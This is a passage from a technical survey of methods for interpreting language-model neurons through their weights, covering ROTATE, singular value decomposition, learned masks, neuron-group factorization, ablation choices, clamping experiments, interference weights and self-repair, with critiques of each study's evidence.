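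To test faithfulness, the researchers had a language model write 40 sentences that fit a channel's description and 40 that did not. A channel passed if the neuron's peak activation was significantly higher on the sentences that fit. To test completeness, they took texts from each neuron's 1,000 strongest activations and found the channel that best matched the hidden state. A judge model then had to pick that channel's description out of five, with the other four taken from different neurons.

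The main comparison was with features from public sparse autoencoders trained on hidden states. For each neuron, the researchers took the 15 features whose dot products with its weights were highest.

| Layer | Faithfulness: ROTATE | Autoencoders | Random | Completeness: ROTATE | Autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 18 | 0.71 | 0.45–0.49 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.40–0.44 |
| Llama, 22 | 0.58 | 0.41–0.46 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.40–0.41 |
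| Gemma, 4 | 0.46 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.36–0.42 |
| Gemma, 18 | 0.47 | 0.35–0.37 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.42–0.49 |

(The autoencoder ranges cover two ways of describing the features. Chance is 0.20 for completeness.)

Two simpler methods failed on Gemma. One took the top 50 tokens from the neuron's own list, labeled them a channel and masked them before repeating the process on the remaining tokens. It scored 0.10 for faithfulness and 0.04 for completeness, so splitting the neuron's token list doesn't recover the groups. The other ran ICA on the token vectors most similar and most opposed to the neuron's weights, and scored 0.25 for faithfulness and 0.18 for completeness.

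The completeness score could be high even if the channels were unrelated to the neuron's weights. The judge receives a text and the description of the channel that best matches the hidden state at that point. Among 50 unrelated channels covering many topics, one would often match the text too. ROTATE also had up to 50 candidate channels, compared with 15 autoencoder features. Repeating the test with channels from another neuron would show how much of the score depends on the neuron's own weights.

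The researchers also combined the channel descriptions into descriptions of whole neurons and compared these with descriptions based on strongly activating texts. On moderately strong activations, ROTATE's descriptions won 63–69% of comparisons against the strongest of these baselines. However, the researchers instructed the judge that a description should win if any one of its themes explained the example, and not to penalize extra themes. This favours descriptions that list many themes, as ROTATE's do.

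### Removing one channel

To test a channel's effect, the researchers removed it from the weights:

$$w'=w-\frac{w\cdot v}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,v.$$

On the input side, the researchers sorted each neuron's strongest examples by the channel that best matched the hidden state. Removing a channel pushed the neuron's activation towards zero on that channel's examples and left it almost unchanged on the others. Some of this effect is automatic, because removal lowers the dot product with the hidden state $x$ by $(w\cdot v)(v\cdot x)/\lVert w\rVert^2$, and the researchers had chosen each channel's examples for their high $v\cdot x$.

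Output weights need a different test, because an active neuron writes all its channels at once. The researchers scaled up a neuron's output weights and substituted them for a token's embedding in a prompt that led the model to repeat words. They counted how many generated tokens were among a channel's top 50. Removing that channel cut the count by 87–90%, while removing a different channel from the same neuron raised it by 14–24% on average, with wide variation.

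This suggests that the model can distinguish the channels when it receives the weights as input. It doesn't show what the neuron does in its usual place, where its output is one small part of a hidden state in a later layer.

### Whether ROTATE could invent the groups

ROTATE searches for directions with clean token lists, so a clean list is not evidence that the neuron uses that group of tokens. Related tokens have similar vectors, so turning almost any vector towards "wasn't" will also move it towards "weren't" and "didn't".

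The penalty in the loss limits the drift only loosely. Turning the channel until it is perpendicular to the neuron adds 1 to the loss, and with a $\lambda$ of 0.3, a 28-fold rise in $1+K$ offsets that. For a neuron with a $K$ of 1, the search could therefore lower the loss by moving the channel to an unrelated direction with a $K$ above 55, if it found one.

The searches without masking kept finding the same direction, and its reported cosine similarity with the neuron was only 0.42, so a single channel seems to point well away from the neuron. Together, the channels reconstruct the neuron's weights with a cosine above 0.95. This is weak evidence that they are the neuron's true parts, because fifty vectors that each had a cosine of 0.42 with the neuron, and were otherwise random, would add up to a vector with a cosine of about 0.96.

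A channel's top tokens can include tokens that the neuron doesn't affect. In the toy example, the channel (1.41, 0) has a cosine of 0.71 with the neuron's output weights, and its top tokens are *cup* and *glass*. But the neuron's vocabulary effect is (0, 1, 0, −1), so the neuron never changes the logit of *cup*.

A check on 20 of Gemma's gate neurons suggests that this may be common. Of the channels' top tokens, 97.1% were outside the top 200 of the neuron's own list, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. Avrahamy and colleagues conclude that ROTATE finds tokens that the ordinary list would never reveal. But random tokens would have nearly the same median rank, about 128,000. Some channels contain tokens from the bottom of the neuron's list, which could also pull the median towards the middle. The full distribution of ranks would therefore be more informative.

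Several controls do support the method:

- Four runs with different random starts, on 50 neurons, found similar channels (an average cosine of 0.9 between matched pairs). The search is therefore stable, although it could also be stable if it were finding groups that exist in the vocabulary rather than in the neuron.
- In OLMo-2-7B, the median kurtosis of neurons' output weights starts near zero and rises sharply early in training, so high kurtosis is something the model learns.
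- The faithfulness scores are well above those for random descriptions. This is the best evidence, because it depends on how the neuron responds to new text.

Even on faithfulness, channels could beat autoencoder features just by being closer to the gate weights, because text that matches any direction close to those weights will tend to activate the neuron. Comparing channels with random directions that have the same cosine similarity to the gate weights would test this. The paper also doesn't report running ROTATE on random weight vectors, which would show how often it finds convincing groups where no real ones exist.

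A simple check for a channel of output weights is to look up its tokens in the neuron's full vocabulary effect, which doesn't change when the weights are divided up. If the effect is close to the vocabulary average for every token in the channel, the neuron doesn't directly promote those tokens, although a neuron in an earlier layer might still promote them indirectly.

### Singular directions of a whole layer

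One can also decompose the output weights of all the neurons in a layer together. If the columns of $W_{out}$ are the neurons' output weights, singular value decomposition gives

$$W_{out}=\sum_i\sigma_i\,b_i c_i^\top,\qquad w_{out}^{(j)}=\sum_i\sigma_i\,c_{i,j}\,b_i.$$

Each $b_i$ is a direction in the hidden state, and $c_i$ has one number per neuron. The second equation splits neuron $j$'s output weights exactly into perpendicular parts, but the directions of those parts depend on every neuron in the layer. Multiplying the output matrix by $b_i$ gives a list of tokens for that direction.

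A 2022 analysis of GPT-2 models popularized this approach. It applied the decomposition to feed-forward weights and to the matrices through which attention heads write to the hidden state. In the later layers, the researchers judged 70–80% of the top 50 directions to be highly interpretable. One attention head had separate directions for writing, recordings, journals and social media. The two ends of a direction often contained different groups of words, such as those for fire and those for ice. The strongest direction usually just separated common tokens from rare ones.

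The analysts also tested random matrices and found no meaningful groups. This control matters less for their method than for ROTATE, because singular value decomposition doesn't use the vocabulary to choose directions. The judgements were subjective, though. When people labelled the directions, those in the middle of the range were the most interpretable, but automatic labels from GPT-3 did not show this pattern.

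*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, a 2026 paper on the GPT-2 family, uses singular value decomposition to pair each direction that a feed-forward matrix detects with the direction it writes. The paper reports that this is orders of magnitude faster than training a sparse autoencoder or a similar model. Keeping only the directions with the largest singular values risks discarding learned structure. *Small Singular Values Matter* compares the weights of trained transformers with random matrices and finds such structure among the smallest singular values as well as the largest.

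Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, let a particular task determine which directions to keep. They give each singular direction a mask value $m_i$ between 0 and 1 and train the values to minimize

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,p_m)+\lambda\sum_i m_i,$$

where $p$ is the original prediction and $p_m$ the prediction with the masks in place. The first term preserves the model's behaviour, while the second favours using few directions. Where a mask is low, the model mostly receives activations from an altered prompt with a different answer, so the masks pick out directions that carry the difference between the two prompts.

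Ahmad and colleagues found that only a few directions matter in attention heads already known to copy names. They also describe directions that consistently shift the logits of " he" and " she", and report that scaling them can control which pronoun the model predicts. The masks depend on the chosen prompts, so a low mask value shows only that the task didn't need that direction.

### Decomposing a layer in blocks

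Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, divide a weight matrix into blocks of columns and decompose each block separately. By default, this splits the 9,216 neurons in a Gemma-2-2B layer into 18 blocks of 512, and in the main comparison they keep two directions from each block. They score each direction by the share of the layer's output that lies along it, minus the share for a random direction. In layer 18, directions from the blocks scored 0.172 on average, compared with 0.016 for the same number of directions from the whole matrix.

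This comparison is unfair to the whole-matrix method. Its 36 directions are perpendicular, so their shares can't add up to more than 1, and their average can't exceed 1/36, or 0.028. Directions from different blocks can all point the same way, so their shares can include the same part of the output many times. A fairer comparison would use the share of the output that each set of directions explains together, which the study measures for the blocks but not for the whole matrix.

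In their steering test, Manvi and Tajreen added each direction to the hidden state and compared the actual logit changes with those the output matrix predicts. For feed-forward directions, the average rank correlation was between −0.03 and 0.07 in the first six layers, between 0.35 and 0.69 in layers 18 to 24, and 0.91 in the last layer. Token lists from early layers are therefore a poor guide to how those directions affect the prediction. They report that all 182 combinations of layer and weight matrix passed their tests, but the steering test required a correlation of only 0.05 and exempted the early layers.

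### Groups of neurons that act together

If a concept depends on several neurons, splitting one of them may miss it. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, look for such groups with semi-nonnegative matrix factorization. They record a layer's activations on many tokens in a matrix $A$, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximate it as

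$$A\approx ZY,\qquad Y\ge 0.$$

Each column $z_i$ of $Z$ is a feature that gives a weight to every neuron, and the method sets all but the largest weights to zero. The matrix $Y$ records how strongly each token uses each feature. Because the entries of $Y$ can't be negative, a token can only add features. For example, if texts about Monday activate neurons 1 and 2, and texts about Tuesday activate neurons 1 and 3, the features could be (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), with neuron 1 in both. A feature's effect on the vocabulary is $W_U W_{out}z_i$.

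Shafran and colleagues found this kind of sharing in GPT-2. Features for the seven days of the week shared a core set of neurons, and each also had neurons of its own. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the core neurons raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to Tuesday raised the logit of "Tuesday" by only 0.5 but lowered those of the other days by 2.2 to 3.3. These neurons therefore favour Tuesday mainly by suppressing the other days, which is easy to miss in a list of promoted tokens.

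The researchers also used features from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to steer the models' text towards a concept. A language model judged the results, and these features did better than sparse autoencoder features in every layer tested. They often matched or beat directions built from labelled examples of the concept. The tests used at most 400 features per layer, far fewer than a large autoencoder has. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), large-scale systematic comparisons are still limited.

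### When to use each method

The full vocabulary effect is still the right place to start, because it doesn't assume how many concepts are involved. If that list is hard to interpret, the next step depends on the question:

| Question | Method | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which concepts might one neuron combine? | ROTATE | Weights | Finding groups that the neuron barely affects |
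| Which directions does a whole layer write to most strongly? | Singular value decomposition | Weights | Mixing concepts, or missing weak directions |
| Which directions does a task depend on? | Learned masks | Prompts for the task, and training | Results that apply only to those prompts |
| Which neurons work together on a concept? | Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization | Activations on suitable text | Missing concepts that are rare in the text |

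ROTATE suits a close study of a few neurons, especially in the middle and late layers, where it scored highest. Tests on 100 neurons took under 30 minutes per layer on one Nvidia H100 GPU. For a whole layer of Gemma, the paper reports 3.8 GPU-hours, but its figure of 11 minutes per channel for 5,000 neurons implies about 17 GPU-hours.

ROTATE is a poor choice for entropy neurons because a clean token group would describe only a small part of their output. Checking how much of a neuron's output weights lies in the effective null space can rule out entropy neurons before ROTATE is applied.

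## Testing whether a neuron does what its weights suggest

An experiment can test a neuron's vocabulary effect by changing the neuron's activation. The logits of the listed tokens should change by the listed amounts, and the change should matter for the model's predictions on the text it normally processes, but either expectation can turn out to be wrong.

### The procedure

1. Before running the model, write down which tokens should rise or fall and by how much, using a typical activation and normalization scale. For a gated neuron, include the sign of the activation.
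2. Run the model on ordinary text and record the neuron's average activation and how often it is active.
3. Replace the activation with its average and record the new logits.
4. Do the same for random neurons from the same layer that write vectors of similar length.
5. Compare the predicted logit changes with the actual ones.
6. Report the changes in probability, KL divergence and loss, both for all positions and for those where the neuron is active.

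In a gated model, the length of a neuron's output weights is partly arbitrary, so matching neurons on length alone in step 4 isn't enough. Multiplying the length by the spread of the neuron's activations solves this. In a sample of 25,600 tokens, the size Stolfo and colleagues used, a neuron that is active at one position in 1,000 would be active only about 26 times, so testing neurons that are active less often requires more text.

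Step 5 is a real test only for neurons before the last layer. For a last-layer neuron with the scale held fixed, the logits must change by exactly the predicted amounts, because the calculation and the experiment involve the same multiplication. An experiment on a last-layer neuron can still show whether the change matters for the prediction and how much of the effect goes through the scale.

Measuring only the change in loss can miss a neuron's role. When Baroni and colleagues ablated three entropy neurons, the entropy changed far more than the loss. Researchers should also report whether the loss rises or falls, because this shows whether the neuron helps.

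A stricter control also matches the amount of damage. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a set of three attention heads. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 closest to the original in depth, damage to task performance and overall change to the prediction. If a result appears only for the original set, the size of the disturbance can't explain it.

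### Choosing the intervention

| Intervention | New activation | What it can show | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | The effect of everything the neuron writes | Zero may be far from its usual values |
| Mean ablation | Its average | The effect of how its activation varies | Leaves any constant contribution in place |
| Resample ablation | Its value on an unrelated text | The same, using values that really occur | Results depend on which text is drawn |
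| Clipped ablation | A baseline average, if it was above that | The effect of extra activity in one context | Ignores activity below the baseline |
| Clamping | A fixed value, often high | What the neuron can do | Says little about what it usually does |

Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 5 and 6, with an average of 5.5. Zero ablation lowers the activation by at least 5 on every token, while mean ablation changes it by at most 0.5. Zero ablation would make this neuron look important even if it only supplies a constant that the rest of the model depends on.

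Removing such a constant can also disturb later layers. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason zero ablation is more aggressive. With zero ablation, the paper's method had to keep more components to preserve the model's performance. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead replaces each component's output with a constant found by optimization.

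*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) shows that zero ablation can strengthen the signal it is meant to remove. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 after a true statement and 3 after a matching false one. Setting it to 4 in both cases removes the distinction, but setting it to 0 puts it well below the false value, so the false statement looks more false than before.

They put every intervention on one scale. If $m$ is the midpoint of the two activations, $\Delta$ is the other statement's activation minus this one's, and $v$ is the new value, the dose is

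$$\lambda=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two statements' activations, and −1 gives the neuron its activation from the other statement. In the example, zero ablation is a dose of −4 for the true statement and +4 for the false one. Mean ablation can also overshoot when the two activations are close together. If the activation is 4.6 for the true statement and 4.4 for the false one, and the average over all statements is 4, the dose for the true statement is −5.

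### The "dog" and "California" neurons

Davies (2025), in *Flash Interpretability*, used clamping to confirm what two neurons in Llama 3.1 8B represent. He found them by multiplying the output matrix by the weights of all 458,752 neurons, turning the results into probabilities, and looking for neurons where one token stood out. For neuron 1,442 in layer 26, that token was "dog", and the other top tokens included "puppy" and words for dog in other languages. For neuron 313 in layer 32, the last layer, it was "California", along with "Sacramento" and "LA".

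He then clamped each neuron to values from −500 to 500. After "My favourite animal is", strong positive values raised the probability of "dog" above 0.9, and strong negative ones reduced it to zero. After "I live in", the probability of "California" rose to about 1, but only with a strong negative value.

The reversed sign is not very surprising, because Davies decoded the neurons' input weights ($w_{in}$), which help to show what a neuron responds to, and not their output weights. The "California" neuron's output weights may point away from the token, as in a depletion neuron. The gate could also have reversed the sign. Davies clamped the output of the up-projection ($w_{in}\cdot x$), which the model normally multiplies by the gate. A slightly negative gate value would reverse the clamp's sign, and since Swish can go down to −0.28, a clamp at −500 could become an activation of up to about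 +139. Checking the output weights and the gate value on that prompt would distinguish the two explanations.

In the chat version of the model, Davies clamped the "dog" neuron at 145 and asked, "What is your favourite animal?" All five answers he printed were about dogs, while one of the unmodified model's five answers named dogs as a favourite. He writes that the clamped model always talks about dogs, but he doesn't report how many trials he ran or give results for random neurons. One of the five answers contains the non-word "houndshounds", so the clamp may have been starting to damage the text. He also looked for a neuron for "Dumbledore" and found a more general one for "wizard". Clamping it made the model talk about wizards but not Dumbledore.

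The experiment shows that these neurons can control the output, but not that they normally do. Davies calls the value of 145 arbitrary and doesn't report the neuron's usual range. For comparison, the activations of the two OLMo-7B neurons described earlier stayed between about -6 and 6. Suppose a last-layer neuron adds 0.05 to a token's log-odds per unit of activation, and the token starts at a probability of 1%. If the scale stays fixed, an activation of 2 raises the probability to 1.1%, while clamping the activation at 145 raises it to 93%.

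If a neuron is clamped at a large enough activation, the prompt has almost no effect on the prediction. The neuron's output makes up nearly all of the hidden state, and the final normalization shrinks everything else towards zero. In the toy model with RMSNorm, clamping the neuron with output weights (1, −1) at 100 gives the normalized hidden state (1.01, −0.99), which is almost the same as the output weights. *Glass* becomes the top token with a probability of 0.54. At an activation of 0.1, *glass* would rise only from 0.237 to 0.257, and *cup* would remain the top token. Even a neuron that is never active on real text could pass a test that clamps it at 100.

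Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, used clamping with better controls. They adjusted each clamp until the prediction had changed by a fixed KL divergence, then generated text with the chosen neuron or feature clamped and with two random ones clamped. A judge model picked which of the three sets of texts matched a description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B's hidden states, descriptions based on the vocabulary effect succeeded 56.5% of the time, compared with 49.2% for descriptions based on activating texts. Descriptions read from the weights were therefore modestly better at capturing what a feature does when amplified.

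They also clamp a feature on 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each and average the change in every token's logit, which can be compared directly with the vocabulary effect. Clamping the neuron to a value from its normal range would make this a fairer test of its ordinary role.

### Large weights that do not help the prediction

A large entry in a token list may not reflect anything useful the model has learned. Anthropic researchers showed this for individual connections in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026). They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a hidden state of 256 coordinates. The model has no normalization, so every direct connection has a fixed strength.

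These connections are called virtual weights. For example, the virtual weight from the token "IN" to the token "E" is the dot product of the embedding of "IN" and the output vector of "E". These weights can't all vary independently, because about 2.1 million numbers in the two token tables determine 16.8 million token-to-token weights. Useful connections therefore bring unwanted ones, called interference weights, which are irrelevant or harmful to the prediction.

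The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN", although none of the three paths to the output ranks "E" first. The top-ranked token is " Mrs" for the direct path from the current token and position, "ely" for attention and "ATION" for the feed-forward layer. The model predicts "E" because all three paths score it fairly high. The largest virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so any effect this weight has on the prediction makes the prediction worse.

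To look for such weights throughout the model, the researchers replaced the feed-forward layer with 4,096 more interpretable features and a correction for the remaining error. This gave 331 million virtual weights, which they scored in two ways. Effectiveness is the Fisher term from earlier, averaged over text. If a weight $w$ adds $sw$ to the logit of token $j$, where $s$ is the strength of its source, then its effectiveness is

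$$\frac{w^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\right].$$

Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\bigl(1-p_j(1-e^{-sw})\bigr)+sw\,\mathbf 1_{j\text{ is correct}}\right].$$

Suppose one weight adds 3 to the logit of a token that has a probability of 0.1% and is never correct. Its effectiveness is 0.0045, and removing it lowers the loss by 0.00095. Another weight adds only 1, but to the logit of a token that has a probability of 30% and is correct 30% of the time. Its effectiveness is 0.105, 23 times that of the first weight, and removing it raises the loss by 0.09.

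The "utions" weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting the weights by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, and the other top tokens are also plausible capitalized endings. But the largest weights are sometimes helpful, as in one feature for Chinese text, whose largest weights are on bytes that begin Chinese characters.

Effectiveness only partly separates helpful weights from harmful ones. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the least effective had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. Within each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. But one feature for the ends of French words had harmful weights among its more effective ones.

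| Weights removed, least effective first | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

The model can therefore do without many of its weights, but it uses many others. In another sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. The researchers estimate that 2.43% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% for 99%. Even 2% of the 331 million weights is more than twice the number of parameters in the original model, so removing interference doesn't make the model simple enough to read.

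The evidence comes from one very small model whose loss was still falling when training stopped, and more training might have reduced some of the interference. The test also removes connections that don't exist as separate parameters, so deleting the "utions" weight from the real model would change other weights too. Still, the same scores work for a last-layer neuron in any model if the normalization scale stays fixed. The weight $w$ is then the neuron's vocabulary effect on a token, and $s$ is its activation divided by the scale.

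### When a later component erases the output

For a neuron in an earlier layer, the vocabulary effect is calculated as if the neuron's output remains in the hidden state through the final layer. Suppose a neuron in the toy model adds (1, −1) to the hidden state and, in response, a later component adds (−0.9, 0.9). Direct logit attribution still shows the neuron raising the logit for *glass* by 1, although the two together raise it by only 0.1.

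Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found this in a four-layer model. They tracked how much of a component's output $b$ remains in the hidden state $a$ by computing the projection ratio,

$$\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}.$$

For one attention head in the first layer, this ratio stayed close to 1 through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to the first head. When the researchers hid the first head's output from the part of these heads that determines what they write, the ratio stayed at 0.91. So the later heads were writing the opposite in response to the first head's output.

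The researchers then built prompts where direct logit attribution gives the wrong explanation. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly predicts "bottom", and the method credits the first-layer head with favouring "bottom" over "top". But the head got about the same credit when they replaced its input with 300 unrelated texts. The same happened with three other prompts, while the credit given to other heads changed a lot. The head therefore wasn't using the prompt to choose the word.

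Three signs point to erasure. The projection ratio falls in later layers. The direct contributions of the early component and the later ones have opposite signs and rise and fall together in size (in this model, their correlation was −0.70). And ablating the early component changes the logits much less than its direct contribution predicts. This evidence comes from one head in one small model, so it doesn't show how common erasure is among neurons. A neuron in the last feed-forward layer can't have this problem, since nothing after it can remove its output.

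Two contributions from the same source can also cancel each other. In the tiny Anthropic model, a feature that is active on line breaks barely depends on the token's position, although its weights suggest that it does. The position reaches the feature both directly and through attention, and the two contributions add up to a nearly constant amount.

### When other components compensate

An ablation can also make an important neuron look unimportant, because later components change their outputs in response. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated component's direct contribution to it. If an attention head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

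One cause is erasure, in which a later component cancels part of an earlier one's output. If the earlier component adds 1 to a logit and the later one subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the earlier one also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda found that the last-layer neuron that compensated most for a removed attention head often made up for 10% or more of the head's contribution. Which neurons compensate depends on the context. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators for more than 16% of the tokens examined.

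The final normalization is another cause, because removing a component can reduce the scale it divides by, which enlarges the other components' contributions. With a logit of 15 and a contribution of 0.5, the removal subtracts about 0.5 but a 2% fall in the scale adds about 0.3, so the logit falls by only about 0.2. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's contribution on average, but treat the figure as a rough indication. Holding the scale fixed removes the effect. Measuring the gap between the logits of two close candidates reduces it, because the same 2% fall adds only 0.04 to a gap of 2.

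Gong and colleagues give an example of compensation in GPT-2 Small, where three heads help to predict "Mary" after "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Removing these heads lowers the lead of the correct name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads take over. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. To find such backups, they remove each candidate head twice, once with the original heads present and once without them, and rank candidates by how much their effect grows. This ranking identified the known backups with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. When the matched random sets described earlier were removed instead of the original heads, the score was 0.40.

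The backups may already have been active before the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues asked four chat models whether statements were true, and used the weights to select neurons and singular directions with words like "true" or "false" in their token lists. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the answer. Many of the others pushed against the correct answer or had no effect on it, despite their token lists. As the researchers weakened the main neurons' signal, this opposition shrank roughly in proportion, and when they weakened the signal enough, it turned into support. Of 81 directions, 52 behaved this way and 16 changed in the same direction as the main neurons.

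This looks more like a constant counterweight than a backup that switches on. The proportional pattern held only within the neurons' normal range, but it also appeared in GPT-2 Small on a task of choosing between names such as Mary and John. Seven of the ten heads tested there followed it, all as counterweights. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that both processes can occur. As ten heads were removed from Pythia-410M one at a time, the heads that suppress copying stopped doing so and the backup heads contributed more. Hiding the removed heads' output from only the backup heads didn't produce the backup response.

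Neurons can also contribute to the same effect without compensating for one another, so Lad and colleagues expect that disturbing one member of an ensemble will do little damage. Ablating the whole group is a natural check, but the change in loss can exaggerate how much the neurons interact. Suppose five neurons each add 1 to a token's log-odds, raising it from 0 to 5. If the token is correct, removing one neuron raises the loss by 0.011, while removing all five raises it by 0.686, or 12 times the sum of the separate effects. The drop in log-odds is exactly the sum of the separate drops, which shows that the neurons don't interact.

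### When the neuron is rarely active where its tokens matter

A neuron can write strongly towards a token but be active mostly in contexts where that token has no chance of coming next. The GPT-2 neuron that seemed to match " though" may be a mild case, since its activity correlated poorly with predictions of that word. Clamping such a neuron has the expected effect on the token's probability, but mean ablation on ordinary text hardly changes it.

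The effectiveness formula can detect this without an ablation. Suppose a neuron's vocabulary effect is 0.3 for "though" and 0.2 for "however", but where the neuron is active, "though" typically has a probability of 0.1% and "however" 10%. The neuron is then about 40 times as effective for "however", although "though" comes first in its list. For a token the neuron lowers, the probabilities should come from a run with the neuron ablated. Otherwise, the token's probability could be low because the neuron suppressed it, and the formula would make the neuron seem to have little effect on it.

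A token list is also an imperfect guide to when a neuron is active. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a language model write sentences that should or should not activate a neuron according to its description. For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, descriptions based on the vocabulary effect passed this test 71% of the time, compared with 86% for descriptions based on activating texts. Guessing would pass about half the time.

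The choice of text can also distort the results. A neuron for Python keywords would look useless on news articles, and one tested only on its strongest activations would look more consistent than it is. Researchers can sample positions across the whole range of activations, then weight the results by how often each activation level occurs. This gives them enough examples of rare levels without exaggerating their importance.
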